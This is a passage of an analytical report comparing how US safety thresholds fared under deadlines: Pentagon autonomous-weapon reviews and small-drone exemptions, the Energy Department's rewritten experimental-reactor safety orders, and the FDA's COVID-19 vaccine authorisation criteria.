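In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The waiver covers the two approvals and the section that governs them, but not the separate section on testing. A weapon that skips the review still has to be tested, but three senior officials no longer have to confirm the results. Since June 2026 the drone portfolio manager has reported to the same deputy secretary, who can therefore waive the review for a programme whose schedule he also supervises.

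It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review or the waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, so either no weapon had met the criteria or at least one had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials declined to discuss specific weapons, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still "largely unforthcoming". Outsiders cannot tell whether any Replicator drone needed a review or passed one.

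The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists two reporting requirements set by Congress. The department must report changes to the directive within 30 days, and must report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, it must also notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days. Each notice must give the reason, the system and the expected duration, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. These details belong in a good acceptance record, although the public may never see them.

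The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unconfirmed whether the department issued the update, and the 2023 text is the latest version known to be public. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to American troops. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents with hastily fielded weapons.

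### The exemption for small drones

The clearest case of a dropped requirement came a year earlier, in the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), dated 10 July. In it, Hegseth told the services to set their own airworthiness and material release requirements for drones and to exempt Groups 1 and 2, "with few exceptions". Airworthiness is a finding that an aircraft is safe to fly, and material release is the approval equipment needs before units receive it. The exemption covers most drones under 56 pounds, the weight at which Group 3 starts.

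Hegseth also removed these drones from the joint minimum training standards and left training to the services. Colonels and Navy captains gained the power to buy, test and authorise them. Weapons safety boards had 30 days to approve or reject requests to arm small drones. The aim was to give every squad cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026.

Hegseth justified this reclassification by saying that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes". That argument has considerable merit. The drones carry nobody, a crash costs little, and a certification designed for aircraft that carry people may take longer than the drone stays useful. The decision was deliberate and documented, and Hegseth had the authority to make it.

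The case for the exemption is weaker for risks to people on the ground. At the same speed, a 50-pound drone hits with 25 times the energy of a two-pound one, yet both are exempt. If small drones are munitions, the risks from batteries and explosives matter more than before, but the memo also called for battery certifications within a week. It contains no accident figures. It also does not define the "few exceptions", so the services decide how much of the old protection to keep.

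The exemption does not cover Directive 3000.09, which the memo never mentions. A ten-pound drone that chooses human targets still needs senior review unless the deputy secretary waives the review. Colonels may test small autonomous drones on their own authority only if the drones are non-lethal and the setting is controlled.

The two documents are hardest to reconcile on software. Hegseth wanted updates within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a quick command approval, and data that would let developers retrain models every night. A cybersecurity check cannot establish that a retrained drone can still tell a tank from a tractor. The directive requires testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, and it allows automated simulations where feasible. Good automated tests might satisfy both documents. But thirty small updates can add up to a substantially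 different weapon even if none of them seems to need a new review. The Shuttle's managers made a similar mistake when they judged each burned O-ring against the last one.

A later memo, on weapons that shoot down drones, set more careful rules for reusing safety reviews. Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026, and *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued it in November. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Where tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals.

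### The AI strategy and its waiver board

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy applied the same approach to software across the department, which was to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It set a target of deploying the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that could waive non-statutory requirements, meaning those set by the department's own policies rather than by an act of Congress.

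The July 2025 drone memo shows the difference between changing policy and changing law. Hegseth could rescind two earlier Pentagon memos on buying drones with a signature, but he had to leave in place the laws that restrict Chinese drones and components. Many of the safety rules in this section are policies, like the rescinded memos. Directive 3000.09 is also a policy, so the board may be able to waive the senior review it requires. However, the directive reserves that waiver for the deputy secretary, and it is not publicly clear which rule would prevail.

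Thirty days is a short time to prepare a model for a new use. A developer tests a chatbot before release mainly for public uses, but a military staff might use the same model to sort intelligence or suggest targets. Contracts and security approvals also have to be completed within the thirty days. However, the thirty-day figure is a delivery target and does not itself cancel any test. The White House memorandum of June 2026 required testing alongside faster adoption and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods.

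The department has also added safeguards while speeding up. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-written code as unverified. A person must review and approve any change that AI makes to a safety-critical function.

No waiver from the Barrier Removal Board is public, so there is no evidence that it has dropped a particular threshold. The board may have granted none, or granted some privately. The new duty to notify Congress covers only waivers under Directive 3000.09, so it would not reveal a waived cybersecurity or certification rule. Counting waivers would also miss changes like the small-drone exemption, because a unit needs no waiver from a requirement that no longer applies to it.

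For a review published in October 2026, GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps towards the principles.

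There is no sign of a waiver in any of these answers. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which GAO's review director distinguished from a formal instruction, so a project team can fall short of them without asking permission. By February 2026, the office that helps teams apply the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

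### Negotiable oversight and the cost of delay

Critics argue that the acceleration turns oversight into an exception to be negotiated. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the June memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The waiver board strengthens the broader argument. When an organisation calls its requirements barriers and appoints a board to remove them, a requirement is at risk as soon as someone senior enough finds it inconvenient, and its defenders must then justify keeping it.

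The counter-drone memo supports part of this. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, and a request left unanswered for 30 days goes to Hegseth's front office. These rules make it easier to approve a request than to reject it. But a written refusal at least records the safety objection, and leaving requests undecided doesn't make anyone safer.

Officials reply that delay also leads to deaths, and the same memo directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. The war in Ukraine strongly supports their argument. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Troops without a defence against drones remain in danger while the Pentagon tests one, however careful the testing is.

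Their best evidence is the mine-resistant vehicle, or MRAP. Robert Gates, defense secretary under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, pushed tens of thousands of these armoured trucks into service. Hicks and Sherman report that casualties among troops riding in them were about 75 per cent lower than in the lighter Humvees they had used before. The vehicle's own effect may differ from that figure, since MRAPs and Humvees did not necessarily travel the same roads or face the same attacks. But the gap is large enough that more people would very probably have died if extra paperwork had delayed the MRAPs by a year.

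GAO judged in 2009 that the rapid purchase had succeeded, but for reasons that limit how far the example applies to other programmes. The programme used only proven technology and products already on sale, kept operational requirements to a minimum, and tested the vehicles while making and fielding them. The Marine Corps' former programme manager added that most programmes could not hope for the same steady support from senior leaders and almost unlimited budget.

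A small reconnaissance drone bought off the shelf has much in common with an MRAP, but software that chooses targets does not. In Replicator's exercises, such software often failed to find targets. An unfinished MRAP might have protected its passengers less well than hoped, but an autonomous weapon with a similar defect could attack the troops it was meant to protect.

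## US experimental reactors: a new overseer, a deadline and rewritten rules

A company that wants to build a commercial reactor in the United States normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up a Reactor Pilot Program and authorise companies' experimental reactors itself. The goal was for at least three to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. The department then rewrote its safety rules for these reactors and gave the new rules to the companies months before the public learned of them.

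### From the NRC to the Department of Energy

Until 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then split it up, and the NRC began regulating commercial reactors in 1975. The Energy Department and its predecessor kept authority over the government's own reactors, used for research and weapons work. By 2025 there were a handful of these reactors, on government land.

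The pilot extended that authority to private designs. The Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025), which sets out the new approval route, covers facilities that companies build and operate "under contract with and for the account of DOE". Such a reactor can be located outside the national laboratories and still avoid NRC licensing. Lyman (2026) calls this framework "legally dubious" in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

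In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from ten companies (listed in Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor*). It offered them no money. The companies were attracted by speed, according to *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026), an NPR investigation. At a June 2025 meeting with industry executives, a department lawyer said, "Our job is to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier." About 30 department experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC reviewed the designs, so some of the old regulator's expertise moved with the work.

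Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Policy for Onsite Nuclear Facilities*, which covers reactors on government land, the energy secretary personally approves the startup of each new reactor. The secretary also had to meet the President's deadline, so the same person was responsible for the schedule and for deciding whether a reactor was ready to start. A "Concierge Team" helps applicants through the process. Its members report directly to the secretary on this work, and the secretary's own representatives make the final decisions on removing obstacles. Nobody has shown that the secretary overruled a safety reviewer, but a reviewer with doubts had no independent regulator to turn to.

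### What changed in the orders

The department regulates its reactors through federal regulations and internal directives called orders. It must publish a proposed regulation and take comments, but it can legally change an order without telling the public. Brumfiel's team at NPR obtained more than a dozen rewritten orders and found that over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the originals, were missing.

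A page count is a crude measure because long rules can be repetitive. The table therefore compares the text of the old facility safety order, the Department of Energy's *DOE O 420.1C* (2012), with that of its replacement for these reactors, the Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2025). The last row comes from the orders on protecting the public and the environment.

| Subject | Old order | New order |
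|---|---|---|
| Workers' exposure to radiation | Within legal limits "and as low as reasonably achievable" | Within legal limits |
| Active safety systems | A qualified engineer for each one | No designated engineer, but records, reviews and control of changes remain |
| Exemptions | Allow 45 days for advice from the Office of Nuclear Safety | Decision within 14 days |
| Reviews of earthquake, flood and other natural hazards | At least every ten years | At least every 20 years |
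| Technical standards that apply to the facility | Contractors "must" satisfy them | Contractors "should" satisfy them |
| Radioactive liquid in sewers the federal government does not own | Prohibited, with exceptions | "Should be avoided", with exceptions |

Some of these edits matter less than they seem. Elsewhere, the new facility order still "requires" contractors to follow applicable standards unless they obtain relief, so the order is inconsistent, and a company and an inspector could each quote a sentence in their favour. The sewer rule still has exceptions. The Department of Energy's *Radiation Protection of the Public and the Environment* (2025) allows a company to discharge material that dissolves or disperses readily in water, provided it limits build-up at the treatment plant and warns the plant's operators of anything unusual. The change matters when a discharge fails those conditions,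 because the department now only advises against it. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Brumfiel that any such move from "prohibited" or "must" to "should be" loosens a regulation. AI developers have made similar edits to their own safety policies.

The groundwater rules are also weaker. Operators must still consider how to avoid contamination, but they "may" identify its possible sources and "may" monitor for it. The order no longer requires the "best available technology" to protect water supplies. It still bans the use of soil columns, the practice of pouring liquid waste into the ground so that the soil filters it.

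Security rules shrank the most. The Department of Energy replaced seven directives, totaling over 500 pages, with one 23-page order, and dropped detailed rules on firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours. Lyman told NPR that companies could now "write their own ticket" on security, a particular worry because several designs use more highly enriched uranium, which thieves might want. The new order, *NE O 470.1* (2025), still makes accepting a security risk a federal function that officials cannot delegate.

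Other central protections survived. Designers must still provide several layers of defence against a release of radioactive material, and the most important active safety systems must still work after any single failure. MCAS on the 737 MAX would have failed that test. The department kept its guideline of a radiation dose of 25 rem for judging whether a design protects the public in an accident. It also announced a design goal of 5 rem for the worst accident that designers must plan for, and presented this as a fivefold increase in the safety margin. But the policy calls the goal an "aiming point", not a requirement, so a design that misses it can still win approval.

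### The engineer who knew the system

The old order required each safety system to have a "cognizant system engineer", who had to know the system's condition and maintenance history, look for trends, start repairs and agree to any design change. The chief engineer in the waterworks example, who knew why the leak limit was 5 millilitres, had a similar role. The new order keeps almost all the related requirements, including design documents, periodic reviews and tests after maintenance, but no longer requires one person to understand how they fit together.

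The case for dropping the engineer role on small reactors is weak. The old order already scaled the duty to the hazard and let one engineer cover several systems, so a small reactor might have needed only one or two engineers. The role also applied only after a facility became operational, so removing it could not have saved much time on design or construction, the work that the July deadline rushed.

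The exemption procedure lost a similar check. Under the old order, the officials who granted exemptions consulted the Office of Nuclear Safety, which is outside the Office of Nuclear Energy. The new procedure leaves out that consultation. Either the Office of Nuclear Energy's approving official or the head of the local field office decides within two weeks.

### What ALARA adds to a dose limit

"As low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, is a duty to keep reducing exposure below the legal limit for as long as the reduction is worth its cost. The annual limits are fixed at 5 rem for a nuclear worker and 0.1 rem from the department's activities for a member of the public.

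Suppose a repair would expose each of 20 workers to 2 rem, which is under the 5-rem limit. Temporary shielding would cut each dose to 0.5 rem and the crew's combined dose from 40 rem to 10. The limit alone would let managers skip the shielding, but ALARA requires them to consider it and to use it if the cost is reasonable.

Whether the shielding prevents any harm depends on how low doses affect people. Regulators have long used the linear no-threshold model, which treats the added risk of cancer as proportional to dose, down to zero. Under that model, the shielding prevents three-quarters of the harm expected from the repair, even though nobody would have exceeded the limit without it. If doses below 2 rem are harmless, the shielding prevents no harm and the money spent on it is wasted.

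The department's case for ending ALARA relies on a July 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory. According to Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*, the laboratory reviewed decades of data on annual doses of 10 rem or less and found that health studies had consistently failed to show a statistical effect. The laboratory recommended keeping the 5-rem limit for workers and dropping all ALARA requirements and limits below it.

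But small effects are hard to detect, so their absence from the data is weak evidence that they do not exist. *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Craig Little of the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety specialists, said there are good data down to 10 rem and "almost no data below that". Little added that regulators do not yet have a good replacement for the current model. A study of more than a million workers could help, and Little thought another $5 million to $10 million would complete it. Lyman points out that all the major radiation protection organisations have reaffirmed the linear model.

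Regulators chose the worker dose limit to keep the risks of nuclear work comparable to those in other safe industries, not to mark the point where exposure becomes unsafe, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300*. They could accept a fairly high limit partly because ALARA was supposed to keep ordinary doses well below it. The limit is still 5 rem, but without ALARA it now has to provide the protection that the two rules used to provide together, and a designer can treat it as a target.

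### The cost of ALARA

Supporters of the change have a serious complaint about cost. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, argues that ALARA was meant to balance the cost of each reduction against its benefit, but that in practice it often means reducing doses as far as possible. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's Office of Nuclear Energy from 2022 to 2024, agrees that people have applied ALARA too strictly and that it is worth reconsidering. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, said that without ALARA, companies could pour less concrete for shielding and let staff work longer shifts. Caffrey accepts that lowering doses cost the industry money but doubts the burden was very serious.

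The society asked federal agencies to apply ALARA as originally intended, which would mean taking the word "reasonably" seriously, not deleting the principle. Deleting it may also save companies less than they hope. Law360 notes that a company selling reactors in places that keep ALARA may have to maintain a second design for those markets.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright formally ended the ALARA principle on 9 January 2026, a date inferred from *DOE kills radiation safety standard* (Camacho, 2026). In his memo, Wright cited the economic burden on nuclear energy and the available scientific evidence. But the department had been removing ALARA from its reactor orders since about August 2025. The presidential order that criticised ALARA had directed the NRC, but not the Energy Department, to reconsider it.

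### Who saw the new rules

Officials told companies at the June 2025 meeting that safety staff, mostly at Idaho National Laboratory, would rewrite the orders. The department approved the new versions over the following months and shared them with the ten companies. It did not put them in the public database where its orders normally appear.

NPR revealed the orders on 28 January 2026. The department replied that it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to develop the rules, but the copies NPR had seen were marked "Approved" and had no draft marking. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that in February the department told NPR, which had filed a freedom of information request, that the orders were now on its Idaho office's website. The published facility order includes a change made that month, so it may differ from the version the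 companies first received.

Also in January, the department proposed relaxing some worker safety rules, such as those on welding and respiratory protection. The law required it to publish the proposal because those rules are federal regulations. The department gave the public no notice of a change to reactor security.

The rewrite was deliberate, and the deputy secretary, who signed the facility order, was entitled to make it, but few of the reasons for it are on record. For example, the new order includes no explanation of why a review of earthquake risk can now wait 20 years. Huff called the changes "very clearly a loosening" that the public should have had a chance to discuss. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC from 2021 until Trump dismissed him in 2025, warned that relaxing standards in secret would damage the public trust that nuclear power needs.

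The department denies having loosened anything. A spokesperson told Zhang that the orders remove burdens that duplicate other requirements, such as those of the Environmental Protection Agency. This is true of some passages; releases into the air, for example, must still meet the agency's standards. But duplication does not explain the lost engineers or the longer gap between hazard reviews. Duplication can also be useful. Campbell pointed out that the old orders took companies through the steps needed to obey other laws, and that a company that reads only "should be avoided" may break the Clean Water Act with a discharge. Hanson doubted that the cuts would even speed up reviews, because detailed rules had told contractors how to comply.

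### Small reactors and smaller hazards

A better defence of lighter rules is that the machines are small. Valar Atomics' Ward 250 was designed to produce 100 kilowatts of heat in its first tests, whereas a large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts, or 30,000 times as much. A reactor that has released less energy has less radioactive waste to escape and less leftover heat to melt its fuel. In a zero-power test, which barely starts the chain reaction, the reactor does not need active cooling, according to New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* (2026). The burden of rules written for a large plant could easily outweigh their benefit for a reactor this small.

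Small test reactors may also make later plants safer. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that nuclear companies have often gone straight from paper designs to full-scale plants and discovered problems at the most expensive stage. The pilot lets them build, test and learn from small reactors first.

This is a good argument for a separate set of rules for small reactors, but the department changed the rules for its other nuclear facilities too. The Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2026), issued on 5 August, replaces the 2012 order for nuclear facilities across the department, including those of the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It covers all three of the department's hazard categories, the highest of which is for facilities where an accident could have significant consequences off site.

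The August order also omits ALARA from its design rules and keeps the 14-day limit on exemption decisions. It goes further than the pilot's order by letting contractors approve their own exemptions from industry codes. Any method they substitute for a code must be at least as safe, but they judge this themselves. Contracts that contain the old requirements keep them until somebody amends the contract. In January, Lyman warned that the pilot's rules might spread to the department's other facilities, and several of those rules did spread within seven months.

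### Four reactors by the fourth of July

The companies met the deadline. The Department of Energy (2026) announced on 4 June that Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 had gone critical at Idaho National Laboratory. According to POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026), Ward 250 followed in Utah on 18 June and was the first reactor under the department's authority to be built and run outside the national laboratories. Deployable Energy's Unity went critical on 30 June, and the next day the Department of Energy (2026) declared that the President's goal had been met.

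That was slightly early, because Trump's order asked for three reactors in the pilot and Unity belonged to a separate initiative called Launch Pad. Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026) reports that the pilot met the target in the early hours of 4 July, when Aalo Atomics' reactor became its third to reach criticality. Oklo's test reactor in Lockhart, Texas, reached criticality on 5 August, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026).

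Huff had said that research reactors usually take at least two years to build, yet Valar's site was empty nine months before Ward 250 went critical. It is hard to say how much the new orders contributed to this speed. Antares, for example, used a type of fuel that the department had spent decades developing, and the fuel's manufacturer credits this with speeding up the test.

The department claimed that the Mark-0 test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". A zero-power test cannot establish this, because it checks the physics of the core and the controls but produces too little heat to test the cooling. Valar was more accurate: "Criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering." In May, Valar hoped to reach power operations, which it called a "massive leap" in complexity, by 4 July. It had begun raising Ward 250's power by the time it announced criticality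 in June.

There appears to be no public report of an accident at a pilot reactor, and no public audit of the programme. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Department of Energy's Oversight* (2026) examined an earlier project under the same Office of Nuclear Energy, a cancelled plant that was to use NuScale reactors, and made five recommendations for improving oversight. A few months at low power without a known accident are mildly reassuring about the designs but are little evidence about the rewritten orders, since a missing system engineer or a postponed earthquake review would matter mainly over years of operation.

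### What the NRC will accept

Even with the department's approval, the pilot's reactors need an NRC licence to sell power, and several developers expected to begin applying in late 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*. The administration hopes the pilot will be a shortcut to these licences. Lyman reports that the NRC has agreed to "greatly restrict" its safety and security reviews of designs that the department has authorised.

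The NRC is also revising its radiation rules. As of March 2026, it planned to propose changes on 30 April, take comments for 30 days and issue final rules in November. Whether it kept to this schedule and what it decided about ALARA are unconfirmed. An NRC official described the department's review as "pretty independent" of the NRC's. Lyman objected that the NRC had not published the study that normally sets out the evidence for such a change, which could also expose the rules to lawsuits.

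If the NRC keeps ALARA, a design that the department approved without it may need more shielding or further analysis to get a commercial licence. A narrow review could miss this difference in standards. Ariane 5's engineers similarly relied on a unit's earlier qualification, which was sound for the rocket it came from. Operating data from the test reactors would be better evidence for a licence than anything a paper design can offer. But the department approved small reactors for experiments, while the NRC would be licensing plants that might run for decades near people who haven't agreed to be part of an experiment.

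## COVID-19 vaccines: thresholds that held under a deadline

President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November 2020, and White House officials resisted a safety criterion that made this almost impossible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept its main criteria and authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December. The Energy Department, by contrast, loosened its reactor rules and met its July deadline.

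### The criteria

An emergency use authorisation lets doctors use an unapproved product during a declared emergency. To issue one, the FDA need only find it "reasonable to believe" that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

The FDA wanted stronger evidence for vaccines because millions of healthy people would receive them. In June 2020, before Pfizer had chosen a candidate for its main trial, the agency published two efficacy criteria in *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*. *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, which the FDA released in October 2020, applied those criteria to emergency use and added a follow-up period.

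Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine lowers the rate of disease compared with a placebo. The trial's estimate had to be at least 50 per cent. In slides from October 2020, the FDA gave several reasons to keep out weaker vaccines. One was that a weak vaccine could make it harder to test better ones. Another was "bio-creep", in which a company wins approval by showing that its vaccine is not much worse than an existing one, and the next company then compares its vaccine with the newly approved one. After a few rounds, regulators could be approving vaccines that barely work.

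The second criterion required the lower end of the confidence interval, the range of efficacy values that fit the data reasonably well, to be above 30 per cent. This guarded against lucky results in small samples. Suppose two groups of equal size have 10 cases with the vaccine and 20 with the placebo. The estimate is exactly 50 per cent, but by the usual approximation the interval runs from about −7 to 77 per cent, so the vaccine might do nothing. With 100 cases against 200, the estimate is the same but the lower end rises to about 36 per cent, and the vaccine passes. The FDA had a particular reason to worry about luck, because the more vaccines companies tested, the more likely it was that a weak one would pass by chance.

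The third criterion was a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, so at least half the participants had to reach that point. Krause and Gruber (2020), who both worked in the FDA's vaccine office, explained the choice in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Side effects with a plausible link to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, and two months left time to notice and evaluate them. The period also provided early evidence of whether protection lasted. Early antibodies peak within two to four weeks of vaccination, so stopping a trial at one month could have made brief immunity look durable.

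The FDA also looked for about five severe cases in the placebo group. If severe illness were at least as common among vaccinated people, the vaccine might be making the disease worse.

### The dispute over two months

Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, later told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that in the summer of 2020 his agency had settled on two months of data and informally told the manufacturers while they were designing their trials. The FDA sent the formal guidance to the White House budget office on 21 September. According to The New York Times' *White House Blocks New Coronavirus Vaccine Guidelines*, Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, objected two days later. He questioned the need for two months of data, complained that the FDA was changing the rules during the trials, and suggested that Hahn was too influenced by career scientists. Trump told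 reporters the same day that the White House "may or may not" approve the guidance.

Alex Azar, the health secretary, contradicted the complaint about changing the rules when he told a House panel that the guidance matched letters the manufacturers already had. A real change would have been serious, since companies had designed large trials around what they understood the FDA to want. WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House* reports that a senior official told the Associated Press there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the two months. The FDA had given such reasons, and the World Health Organization was proposing three months of efficacy data.

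The White House could hold up the document because a 2019 executive order had tightened control over agencies' non-binding guidance. But the FDA did not need White House approval for the papers it was preparing for a 22 October meeting of its outside vaccine advisers. On 6 October it posted those papers online, with an appendix summarising its advice to manufacturers, including the two months. Hahn told the White House the papers were coming but did not ask permission. The FDA issued the formal guidance hours later, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020), and Hahn recalled that Meadows had phoned to say it was approved. Trump called the rules "another political hit job".

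In KUNC's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020), two unnamed officials denied that anyone had blocked the guidance and described an ordinary review. The subcommittee, which called it a block, had a Democratic majority and was investigating a Republican administration. But its account relies heavily on Hahn, whom Trump had appointed, and the Associated Press's source had confirmed the block at the time.

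The manufacturers already knew the criteria, so the FDA could probably have applied them without publishing anything. But publication let outsiders check whether the agency kept to them. When the advisers met, the FDA recorded broad agreement that the evidence for an authorisation should not fall below the October standard, and some advisers thought two months of follow-up was too short. After that meeting, officials could not have accepted six weeks without outsiders noticing.

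The pressure returned in December. On the evening of the 10th, after the advisers had reviewed Pfizer's application, Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to authorise the vaccine. Meadows called him the next day and, according to press reports, told him to resign if the FDA did not issue the authorisation by nightfall. Hahn told the subcommittee only that Meadows had made an unfinished remark that might have been about Hahn's job. The FDA already had the evidence by then, so the pressure could affect only what time it announced the authorisation.

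### The Pfizer–BioNTech result

The trial counted people who fell ill with COVID-19 at least seven days after their second dose. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* gives 8 cases among 17,411 people in the vaccine group and 162 among 17,511 in the placebo group.

- Rate with the vaccine: 8 ÷ 17,411 = 0.046 per cent
- Rate with the placebo: 162 ÷ 17,511 = 0.925 per cent
- Ratio of the two: 0.046 ÷ 0.925 = 0.05
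- Efficacy: 100 × (1 − 0.05) = 95 per cent

The trial's own analysis used cases per 1,000 person-years, which adjusts for differences in how long people were observed. The two groups were so similar that the result is the same.

*nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* gives the interval as 90.3 to 97.6 per cent, so the lower end was three times the required minimum. With the same number of placebo cases, the vaccine group could have had 80 cases instead of 8 and still passed both efficacy criteria. The trial met the follow-up criterion more narrowly. Good Morning America's *FDA scientists report Pfizer vaccine safe, effective* quotes the agency's finding that about 38,000 participants had a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose.

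### Where the time came from

Vaccine developers usually finish small safety trials before they plan larger ones, and wait for good results before paying for mass production. Pfizer and BioNTech merged the second and third phases into one trial, as *From Bench to the Clinic* describes, and enrolled more than 43,000 people at 152 sites. Widespread infection also shortened the trials. An efficacy trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill, which took months instead of years.

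Manufacturers meanwhile made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed, they would have to throw its doses away, but the loss would be financial. Through Operation Warp Speed, the US government paid several companies to develop vaccines and start production this early. Pfizer took no development money from the programme and carried more of the risk itself, but the government had agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if its vaccine was authorised.

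The FDA reviewed material as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete file. It wanted manufacturing data at least a month before an application and notice within 24 hours of any interim result that a company planned to rely on. Pfizer applied on 20 November and received authorisation three weeks later. None of these measures required the FDA to accept a weaker vaccine. It still expected each factory to produce at least three batches to show consistent quality.

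### What the FDA gave up

Moving quickly did leave the FDA with less evidence than usual. For a full licence, it generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up, and many trials run far longer. Median follow-up in two trials of the shingles vaccine Shingrix was 3.1 and 3.9 years. In December 2020, nobody could know how well the COVID-19 vaccine would protect people a year later. The FDA acknowledged this in its briefing document, which had a section on unknown benefits, unknown risks and gaps in the data. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the section covered the duration of protection, the effect on transmission and the possibility of worse disease after vaccination.

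One FDA expectation did not hold. The agency wanted companies to keep their placebo groups going "for as long as feasible" after authorisation, because comparison with unvaccinated people is the best way to measure fading protection and late side effects. But once a 95 per cent effective vaccine was available, it was hard to justify withholding it from volunteers. Companies offered it to them, and *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* notes that this made a long blinded comparison impossible. The FDA's wording left room for this because it set no minimum period.

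The best-known side effect to emerge later was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. In 2021 surveillance systems in Israel and the United States linked it to the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines, and the FDA added a warning that June. Most cases occurred in teenage boys and young men within days of the second dose. The highest rates in American reports, among boys of 16 and 17, were about one case per 10,000 second doses. Most patients recovered quickly with treatment.

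The trial missed myocarditis because it was too small. Cases usually appeared well within two months, so watching the same people for another four months would hardly have helped. About 19,000 of the 38,000 participants in the safety data had been assigned to the vaccine. If a side effect never appears among 19,000 people, a standard rule of thumb puts its highest plausible rate at 3 ÷ 19,000, or about one in 6,300. The trial could easily miss a rarer effect, especially one concentrated in a group that made up a small part of the participants. Surveillance of millions of recipients revealed the risk, and the FDA had expected applications to include a plan for active safety follow-up.

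### Hydroxychloroquine under the same law

On 28 March 2020 the FDA had used the same legal power to authorise hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. Trump had been promoting hydroxychloroquine for more than a week. In its authorisation letter, the FDA (2020) described the evidence as "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data", meaning laboratory experiments and reports on individual patients. It also waived the usual rules on good manufacturing practice and gave the authorisation no fixed expiry date.

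| | Malaria drugs, March 2020 | Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence in people | Reports on 100 patients in China and 20 in France | Randomised trial of more than 43,000 people |
| Standard | The law's general wording | The law plus published numerical criteria |
| Recipients | Hospital patients who could not join a trial | Mostly healthy people |
| Later decision | Revoked after 79 days | Full licence in August 2021 |

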